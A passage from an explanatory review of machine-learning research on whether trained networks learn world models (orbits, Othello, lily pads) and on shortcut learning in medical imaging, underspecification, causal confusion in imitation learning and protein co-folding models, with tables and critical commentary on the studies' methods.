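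Predicting the strength of the force was also an awkward test of Newtonian knowledge. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the mass is very hard to infer from the planet's positions, even though the force is proportional to it. Vafa and colleagues tried to solve this by adding two labelled points from each test system to the fine-tuning data. Anyone who knew Newton's law could work out the mass from one of these points, but the network had to store information about each of a thousand systems in its parameters. The forces also differ by up to a factor of about two billion across the sampled masses and distances, and ordinary training on squared error gives the weak ones almost no weight.

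The oracle's task was much easier. It looked up the two labelled states most similar to the one being tested and used their forces. Vafa and colleagues tested it on the 5,000 points closest to labelled ones, so copying a neighbour's answer was often nearly enough. Its success shows that the labels contain the necessary information, but not that a neural network given the true state could learn the law by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a similar network with masses and velocities as inputs would be a fairer comparison.

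These problems do not explain every failure. In another version, each system had two bodies of similar mass, so both masses visibly affected the motion. The network's scores were still poor, and the formula was m₁/eʳ. Like gravity, this force grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance, but it follows a different law. The problems also can't easily explain the errors in the arrows for our solar system, because the arrows' direction doesn't depend on mass.

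Vafa and colleagues gave a similar puzzle to three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's whole path and the strength of the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other points were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Lily pads and Othello boards

Networks trained on the frog's calls scored well with two or three lily pads, but their scores fell as the number of pads rose to five. The transformer did worse than the recurrent networks and similar newer models, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary.

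In Othello, the trained networks' top predicted moves were legal at least 99 per cent of the time. The table compares their scores with those of networks that had no Othello training before the random-label tasks.

| Type of network | Respecting state: untrained | Respecting state: trained | Distinguishing state: untrained | Distinguishing state: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
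| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning to predict moves did not raise either of the transformer's scores. Vafa and colleagues take the Othello results as evidence that the networks do not use the board when they learn something new.

I think the untrained transformer's high scores cast more doubt on the test than on the trained transformer. A network with random parameters has learned nothing about Othello, so it must be possible to score well without tracking the board. Every test input was the beginning of one of 210 ten-move openings. A network that registered only which squares were filled, and not the colours of the discs, would score 1 for respecting state, because identical boards have the same squares filled. It would also score nearly 1 for distinguishing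 state, because about 90 per cent of the pairs of inputs differ in the number of moves, and therefore in which squares are filled. Vafa and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing openings that reorder the same ten moves, but the shorter beginnings of those openings still fill different squares.

The scores also depend heavily on the number of labelled examples. With 10 examples, the trained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. Its knowledge of Othello before fine-tuning was the same in both cases. A network that tracks the board perfectly might still make the same guess for many boards when it has seen only 10 random labels, which would lower its score for distinguishing state.

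Learning to predict moves first helped the transformer a lot on new tasks that depended on the board. Its accuracy in classifying whether the board held more black or white discs was 95.6 per cent with this training and 75.4 per cent without it. On whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 per cent.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on such tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but their tables do not support this. They combine the two scores into a ratio, the respecting score divided by one minus the distinguishing score, and report the correlations without their signs. Correlations calculated from the published scores of all ten networks are almost exactly the reported sizes, but a higher ratio goes with worse performance. The ratio's correlation with accuracy at judging whether Black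 has more discs along the edge is −0.96, largely because the untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio (22.8) and the lowest accuracy on that task. The score for respecting state is a better predictor by itself, and has a correlation of about +0.5 with accuracy at comparing the numbers of black and white discs.

### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't rely on the whole board, they may, as Vafa and colleagues suggest, group together boards that allow the same legal moves. The training objective gives a reason to expect this, because the possible next moves are the same for two such boards, even if the games later diverge. The transformer's lower scores on the lily pads might have a related explanation. It can go back to the list of moves at each step, so it has less need to keep details that may matter later, while a recurrent network has to carry them all forward.

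After Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on random labels, its score for distinguishing Othello boards was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. The other four types of network showed the same pattern, both in Othello and on the lily pads. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

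The distance between pads could also explain the difference in scores. On a row of five pads, the three middle pads allow the same calls. Two different middle pads are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pads that allow different calls are on average 2.3 steps apart. A network that simply gave nearby pads similar labels would produce the same pattern. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also tend to be alike in other ways.

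The reconstructed boards are better evidence, since random errors would often change the legal moves. But grouping by legal moves can't describe everything an Othello network represents. Linear probes have correctly recovered the state of almost every square from such a network, and editing its representation of the discs changed the moves it predicted. The network may represent the whole board but, after brief fine-tuning, rely mostly on the parts that matter for the next move.

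### Ellipses or forces?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit network failed to learn Newton's law and ask how to fix the failure. They first blame the 7,000 coordinate bins. Each bin has its own embedding, which is random at the start of training, so the network starts with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, predicting the coordinates from the embeddings with a linear readout gave an R² of only about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds.

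Liu and colleagues studied this problem in small networks trained on sine waves. The error in the map, measured as 1 − R², followed

error ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplied the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data cut it by slightly more than half.

They argue that a network with a poor map can't have a world model, since it can't calculate a force without knowing the distance. That seems too strong. The embeddings are only the network's first step, and a network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must recover accurate positions at some later step.

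Liu and colleagues then built networks that receive coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors grew so quickly that the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this. When both kinds of network used their best settings, the networks that received ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than those with bins at every size of training set.

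The networks still did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues changed how many past positions each network could use. The table gives the R² of the best linear probes for two kinds of quantity. The ellipse quantities are the lengths of the orbit's two axes and a vector that describes its direction and elongation.

| Past positions available | Ellipse quantities | Force |
|---|---|---|
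| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The change between them was gradual, and networks that could use more positions predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this greater accuracy to the ellipse method's resistance to noise. If each position is wrong by about 0.01 and the positions are 0.2 time units apart, a velocity calculated from two positions will be wrong by about 0.07, or 7 per cent for a planet with a speed of 1. A fit to 100 positions averages out much of this error. Someone choosing the more accurate network would therefore reject the Newtonian one.

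### How much the force probes show

All this evidence comes from probes, and a probe for force has an easy task in these networks. For short time steps, physics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Liu and colleagues used a time step of 0.2 and gave every star the same strength of gravity (GM = 1, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the star's mass). On a circular orbit of radius 1, the acceleration is 1, so the last term should be 0.04, close to the exact value of 0.0399. A linear probe that can read the current, previous and predicted positions from a network can therefore combine them to get the acceleration, which gives the direction and size of the force along each axis. For slowly curving orbits, this should work in any accurate network that keeps those positions in a form the probe can read.

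Although the total strength of the force can't be calculated from the positions by simple addition, it is still a fixed function of the planet's position, which the network receives as input. Liu and colleagues did not change the force in the activations to see whether the predicted path bent accordingly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show what a probe can miss, using a simulated cart that swings up a pole. They added errors to a model's rule for the next state but left its record of the current state intact. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, with an R² of 1, while a planner that relied on the model did worse and worse.

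Calculating something like a force would help the network that is given only two positions, though, because it has to predict how far the path will bend away from a straight line without a long history from which to fit an ellipse. I think it probably does use the force, but the argument for this comes more from the task than from the probe.

Two positions are enough only because every star in the data has the same mass. They show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star pulls on it. In Vafa and colleagues' data, however, the heaviest stars have ten times the mass of the lightest, so a network limited to two positions could not predict those orbits accurately. It would need at least a third position to determine how sharply the path curves.

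### When the ellipse is wrong

For a lone planet and a star of constant mass, the ellipse follows exactly from Newton's law. It also gives the right answer to some interventions. If someone launches the planet from another place or at another speed, it follows a different ellipse unless it escapes. An ellipse can therefore do more than Liu and colleagues suggest when they describe their Keplerian networks as curve-fitters that in effect memorize the training distribution. Freeborn contrasts Kepler's account with a smooth curve drawn through a planet's recorded longitudes and latitudes. The curve fits each angle as a separate fact, while a few numbers describing the ellipse explain all of them. Freeborn counts Kepler's account as greater understanding, even though it includes no force.

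The ellipse stops predicting the orbit correctly when the forces change. Suppose a planet moves at a speed of 1 on a circular orbit of radius 1, and the star's mass suddenly doubles. The planet is now too slow to stay on the circle. Under Newton's law, it will fall to a third of its original distance from the star and then swing back out, while a model that continues the old curve will predict that it stays on the circle. Adding a second star would also make the ellipse wrong, but one could still calculate the planet's motion with Newton's law by adding the pulls of the two stars.

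Neither of Liu and colleagues' networks has learned how a heavier star or a second star would affect the orbit. The short-context network, which sees two positions, learned the force for a single star of fixed mass, so if the star's mass doubled, it would keep using half the correct force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they are speculating when they claim this network would adapt better to unfamiliar conditions. A sudden push to the planet would be a fairer test because it wouldn't change the star's gravity. After two new positions, the short-context network would have all the information it needs, while the long-context network's input would still include up to 98 positions from the old orbit, which could mislead it.

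### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute that the orbit network failed to learn about the force. They argue that fine-tuning destroyed what it had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared ways of extracting the force, using 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
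|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Among the neurons it altered most, the strongest correlations with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of 1. A network can reduce its error on such data without keeping all the information needed to predict orbits around stars of other masses.

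This is good evidence that a network can fail after fine-tuning even though the relevant information was there beforehand. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because Internò and colleagues trained the linear probe on data like the original training set, with its full range of stars, while the network was fine-tuned only on the narrow set. They also list a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.001, which controls the size of each training step. Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 and found that 0.0002 worked best when they fine-tuned the network to predict force vectors. Larger steps could well have done more damage.

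Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to simulate exploding stars but predicted them badly. Linear probes for the gas's internal energy reached correlations of about 0.2 at best in the frozen networks, but the correlation was 0.71 after full fine-tuning. The network had evidently learned the new task from the fine-tuning labels. A success after fine-tuning therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network, which Vafa and colleagues included for Othello.

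### Is it the inverse-square law?

Internò and colleagues go further and say that their probe recovers the inverse-square law, but a correlation of 0.91 can't establish that. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 5, 1/r and 1/r² have a correlation of 0.98, so a network that represented the wrong law could score just as well.

They also ran symbolic regression on the probe's predictions. Their preferred formula is 0.1/r² plus a sine term, which they label residual noise. The first term has the inverse-square form, but they do not show that the sine term is small. Another of their candidates, 1/(1/r + 1.16), increases with distance. It gives a force of 0.46 at a distance of 1 and 0.79 at a distance of 10, whereas gravity should fall to a hundredth of its strength over that range. Vafa and colleagues' five formulas showed how unstable this kind of search can be, and picking out the familiar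 term from one formula does not solve that problem. The probe also did badly on some real planets, with a correlation of about 0.4 for Venus and an average error of about 70 per cent for Uranus.

The linear probe on the raw positions is a weak control, because force is not a linear function of position. The rise from 0.45 to 0.91 shows that the network has transformed the positions in a way that makes the force easier for a linear probe to recover, but any network that represents the distance to the star might do the same. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of the rise came from training.

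Vafa and colleagues do not seem to have replied to either paper, but some of what they said in 2025 bears on both. They repeated the familiar warning that when several descriptions of the state can be read from a network, a probe cannot show which one the network uses. That warning applies to the frozen force probe. In the MIT interview, Vafa said that the team was asking only whether such models had developed a world model so far, not whether they could. Liu and colleagues' short-context network was trained differently, so it does not contradict the original result. In the original paper, Vafa and colleagues even called building physical assumptions into networks promising.

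The results from the frozen network and the fine-tuned one are compatible too. The network probably contained useful information about force, and ordinary fine-tuning on a few labels did not make good use of it. That failure matters to anyone adapting such a network to a new task. But it also weakens the inference that a network with a poor inductive bias score has no world model, because the score depends on the fine-tuning method as well as on the information in the network.

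### Pointing at the star

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to the simplest part of the problem, the direction of the force. They trained transformers about the size of the original on 100,000 single-planet systems, then fine-tuned every parameter using 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored each predicted force by its cosine similarity with the true direction, so a prediction that points straight at the star scores 1.

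The ordinary network averaged 0.337, the score it would get if its arrows were always about 70 degrees off. A second network received positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own representation of each body would change. It averaged 0.544, which supports Liu and colleagues' view that the form of the input and the training objective matter. That score is still poor for a task that requires only pointing at the star. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, so their results do not show how much it had learned before fine-tuning.

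When they doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the averages fell to 0.271 and 0.413. As Christou and colleagues note, a heavier star pulls harder but in the same direction, so this test measures how accurate the arrows are on unfamiliar orbits, not whether the network has learned how mass affects the force. The force results also come from a single training run for each network. Under ordinary conditions, another version, which calculated each body's next move from its distance and motion relative to the others, predicted positions with less than half the squared error of the network with the best arrows.

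## Shortcut learning: right answers for the wrong reasons

An orbit network trained on stars of one mass can fit its training data without learning how a heavier star would change a planet's path. Image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "cow" or "pneumonia", have a similar problem. If the cows in a classifier's training pictures nearly always stand on grass, a rule that detects grass will label most of them correctly.

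Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut. It works on the training examples and on new examples from the same source, but fails when the source changes in a way that the intended rule would survive. (This is unrelated to the step-saving computations in transformers, which can be exactly correct.)

In their simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. Testing it on new pictures with the same arrangement could not reveal which rule it had learned. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, the network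 did no better than guessing, which showed that it had relied on position.

A shortcut differs somewhat from a wrong world model. A classifier outputs a label, not the next state of the world, so it may have no world model. A shortcut can also rely on something true, such as the fact that cows spend a lot of time on grass. But both fit the training distribution, and both show up when the correlation they rely on breaks, as when a cow is on a beach.

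### Which hospital took the X-ray?

In the best-known medical example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH X-rays and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana ones. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the software that labelled their X-rays also counted cases where the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

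The researchers evaluated their networks by AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai and NIH together | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
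| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test, but much lower within either hospital. The difference comes from pairs of patients at different hospitals. In about three-quarters of all pairs in the mixed test, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other was at the NIH, so recognizing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital, placing Mount Sinai higher, scored 0.861.

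A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most other parts of an NIH image were also enough to identify the hospital. As with a probe, this shows that information about the hospital was available in the X-rays, but it doesn't show that the pneumonia network used it.

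Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5 per cent of these 20,000 patients had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
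| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing a patient's hospital helped predict pneumonia, the networks did better on patients from the same two hospitals and worse in Indiana. This is good evidence that they used the hospital as a clue. The evidence that this harmed diagnosis elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. Still, all four unbalanced training sets led to lower scores there than the balanced one did.

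The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in the original experiment does not show that the network became worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana. The shortcut made the mixed test score of 0.931 misleadingly high. All the Indiana patients came from one hospital system, so recognizing the system couldn't help to rank them. The fair comparison for 0.815 is with the scores within single hospitals, 0.805 and 0.733, and it is higher than both. In Indiana, the network also beat both networks trained at one hospital.

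### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. The networks could therefore use any difference between the collections to tell positive X-rays from negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset from 408 X-rays from publications and websites, most of them positive, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also built a dataset in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain.

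DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the typical dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from it, but only 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the typical dataset. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the networks lost about half of their skill in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. Simpler networks lost about as much. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in what the labels meant does not seem to explain the gap.

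To find out what the networks were using, the researchers edited the X-rays. Most chest X-rays carry a marker, often a letter, that shows left from right, and the marker's style differed between collections. The researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's estimate of the probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The estimate for the positive patient fell only from nearly 100 per cent to about 99 per cent, so the network was also using other evidence, which may or may not have been medically relevant.

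This is stronger evidence than the fall in AUC, because the swap was an intervention that changed only the marker in the picture.

### Newer medical models

Both studies used DenseNet-121, a network design from 2017. Researchers now often use models that look for many diseases at once, or foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. *RoentMod* (2025) tests such models with a tool that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray while keeping the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged the edited images realistic 93 per cent of the time. *RoentMod* reports that the models treated signs of one disease as evidence for another, and that adding edited images to the training data removed this shortcut. The shortcut can raise a test score because some diseases often occur together, but it will mislead a doctor whose patient has only one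 of them.

Foundation models can still pick up hospital cues. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews a test of 20 such models on tissue images from 34 medical centres. In several models, the representation of an image depended more on which centre it came from than on the biology. When the testers deliberately linked centres with diagnoses, models that made information about the centre easier to use made more errors.

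The same review also describes how a researcher filtered the activations of a tissue model called UNI to remove information about the hospital. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. So most of the disease information was separable from the hospital information, even though both were easy to read from the original activations.

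Some shortcuts are harder to find than a metal token, which is obvious once somebody points it out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes work in which networks used cues that are not obvious to people. It also notes that a patient's age, sex or race can affect the predicted diagnosis in several kinds of medical image.

### Equal scores, different rules

In the hospital example, the shortcut improved the score on the mixed test, whereas with the stars and moons, shape would have worked just as well as position. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these two situations. If a shortcut improves the score, the best predictor for the training distribution has to use it. If it only does as well as the intended rule, the training procedure is "underspecified", and details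 such as the random starting parameters can determine which rule the network learns.

One of their examples is a model of an epidemic with just two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infections grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

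If the early data show a growth rate of 0.3 a day, β could be 0.8 with an infectious period of 2 days, or 0.35 with a period of 20 days. Both fit the early data equally well, but in the model about 8 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 58 per cent in the second. If people halve their contacts, and so halve β, the growth rate falls to −0.1 with the short infectious period, which ends the epidemic, but only to 0.125 with the long one, which just slows it. Even a model with exactly the right equations can therefore give the wrong answer about an intervention.

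D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs, distorted versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
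|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

On pixelated photographs, two random copies of the network would typically differ in accuracy by almost 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 on ordinary photographs. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on distorted ones. Pairs of copies gave different labels to 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet.

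But all 50 copies did badly on pixelated photographs, and the average fall of 56 points is far larger than the differences between them, so the random seed explains only a small part of the failure. The rest could come from information that pixelation destroys. It could also come from shortcuts that every copy learned because they all had the same design and training data, and changing the seed can't reveal those.

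The differences matter more when they affect a particular shortcut. The researchers made 100 versions of the language model BERT and trained them to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate, but they varied a lot in their tendency to link professions with a gender. The correlation between that tendency and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A user who chose between them by accuracy would have almost no idea how much each relied on stereotypes.

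The medical results were more mixed. Ten versions of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more in performance on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. There were fewer of these pictures, but that didn't fully explain the extra variation. The researchers also tested ten versions of a skin-disease model on four skin types, and found variation that was hard to attribute to chance for only one skin type.

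In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called this general problem the Rashomon effect, after a film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. His example was a search for the best five predictors out of 30. There are 142,506 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well while implying that different variables matter. A neural network has far more ways to fit its data. D'Amour and colleagues add that models that fit about equally well can make different predictions once conditions change, so the choice between them affects more than interpretation.

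### The driver who brakes because the brake light is on

In these examples, something outside the model changes the conditions, but a model that acts can also change them itself. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to drive by predicting what an expert driver did in each situation. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network could learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it.

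The rule "brake if the dashboard brake light is on" can match a driver's recorded braking almost perfectly. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once, for five seconds. The rule is wrong in the frame where she starts to brake, because the light is still off, and in the frame where she stops braking, because it is still on. It is right in the other 598 frames, an accuracy of 99.7 per cent. But a car that follows this rule will never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. If the dashboard were covered, the network would have to learn from the pedestrian in the road.

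The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple control tasks and video games by showing the network its previous action. In Pong, the extra information made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. The previous action in the recordings reflected the expert's good judgement, but during play it was the network's own, so the network could keep repeating a mistake.

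They also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one without it, but covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). This fits the explanation, although the collision counts varied widely and the experiment doesn't show which part of the car's history caused the worse driving.

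To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, plus a signal marking which ones were hidden. This in effect produced a separate policy, or rule for choosing actions, for every subset. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the inputs were position, velocity and the previous action, so there were eight possible policies. The researchers ran different policies, recorded their scores and used linear regression to estimate which inputs helped. A policy that relied on the previous action did badly as soon as it controlled the car, so the researchers could detect the mistake from its score.

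The method found the right inputs within tens of attempts in both MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose 14 inputs have 16,384 possible subsets. The regression treated each input's contribution as separate, so the method did not have to try every subset. It also greatly improved the scores in three Atari games.

However, the repair requires someone either to let the network act and score the results, or to ask the expert what to do in selected situations. Asking the expert did not work for the Atari games. The inputs also have to correspond to separate causes. When the researchers mixed the three MountainCar inputs by rotating them, performance fell, because hiding one mixed input removed some information about each original input. They did not test the method on a realistic driving task.

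Later methods try to avoid some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with networks that copy the previous action, and needs no trial runs during training. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as a common problem, and uses records of where people look to guide the network towards the relevant part of the image. *CIVIL* (2025) explains why a robot may need this kind of outside information. If a cup always stands next to a bowl during training, the robot can learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, and will still pick up the cup every time.

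### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

Despite these cases, accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy after the data shifted. In many cases, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line once both scales were stretched near 0 and 100 per cent. The line explained 99.6 per cent of the variation for a new version of the ImageNet photograph test, and 98.4 per cent for satellite pictures from later years.

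The models still lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount. With a slope of 0.7 on the stretched scale, for example, a model that is 90 per cent accurate on familiar data would be about 81 per cent accurate after the shift, and a model at 99 per cent would fall to about 95 per cent. Models usually stayed on the same line when their size changed or when they were trained for longer on more of the same data.

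This is consistent with the experiment with 50 random seeds. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, so differences in general ability could explain most of the results. The 50 copies had almost the same ability, so ordinary accuracy could predict little about how they differed. The line is therefore a good reason to prefer a much more accurate model, but a poor way to choose between two models with nearly equal scores.

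A straight line also doesn't show that the models have avoided shortcuts. If every model relied on the same background cue to a similar degree, they could all lose accuracy together and still form a line. Something like this may happen with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Models that had never trained on it lost less accuracy between the original test and its reproductions than models that had, so some of the usual loss seems to come from fitting peculiarities of the original collection.

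The relation fails in some important cases. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals, accuracy on images from a hospital that was not in the training data ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. For small photographs with random noise added, the line explained only 44 per cent of the variation, but it explained 93 per cent when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the relation also failed when models fitted every training label exactly, including wrong ones, in data that also contained a misleading correlation. The relation held when the researchers stopped training earlier or used correct labels.

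Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical model that helps explain the pattern. It assumes that the shift pushes the data in a random direction, independent of what the classifier uses. If the data have thousands of dimensions, such a push will almost always miss the features that the classifier relies on most, so every classifier loses accuracy in a similar, predictable way. If someone chooses the direction to hurt particular classifiers, the straight line can disappear. Moving to a new hospital may be closer to this second situation, even though nobody chose the hospital to fool the network, because a network trained to use the style of one hospital's images relies on what changes at the next one.

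### Reading a failed or successful test

A failure after a shift shows that the model depended on something the shift changed. To call that dependence a shortcut, researchers have to rule out simpler explanations, such as blurrier images, harder cases or labels with a different meaning. Miller and colleagues think the reproductions of CIFAR-10 are partly just harder for current methods. Changing a single feature while keeping the correct answer fixed, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, leaves much less doubt.

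Success at a new hospital is harder to interpret, because a shortcut may work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken at unfamiliar hospitals. If men are more likely to test positive at both the old hospital and the new one, a network can use sex as a clue in both. Some of the networks' remaining performance in external tests may therefore have come from shortcuts that also worked at the new hospitals.

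Checking the dataset for shortcuts has the same limit. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks that each use only one kind of cue, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. They could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a popular collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts that the networks didn't test for, such as other markers or differences in how patients stood. The theorems about agents that handle every intervention avoid this problem only by assuming that the agent succeeds on all the shifts.

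## Prediction models in science and video under changed conditions

Models of physical systems allow cleaner tests than a move to a new hospital, because researchers can change one cause, determine the expected effect from theory, simulation or experiment, and compare it with the model's prediction. They have done this with models of proteins, cells, weather and video.

### Proteins: binding sites that no longer fit

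A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and a drug or other small molecule (a ligand) often attaches to it in a pocket called the binding site. Co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, take the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure and predict where the atoms of both will be. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if it places the ligand within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of its measured position.

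By this standard, AlphaFold 3 is right about 81 per cent of the time on a common test, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*). When the programs receive the location of the pocket, AlphaFold 3 reaches 93 per cent and a traditional physics-based program reaches about 60 per cent.

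Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP and ran physics simulations to see whether ATP would still bind.

| Replacement amino acids | Where the models put the ATP | Chance of binding in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None (original protein) | In the pocket | 61% |
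| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | In the pocket, in much the same position | 42% |
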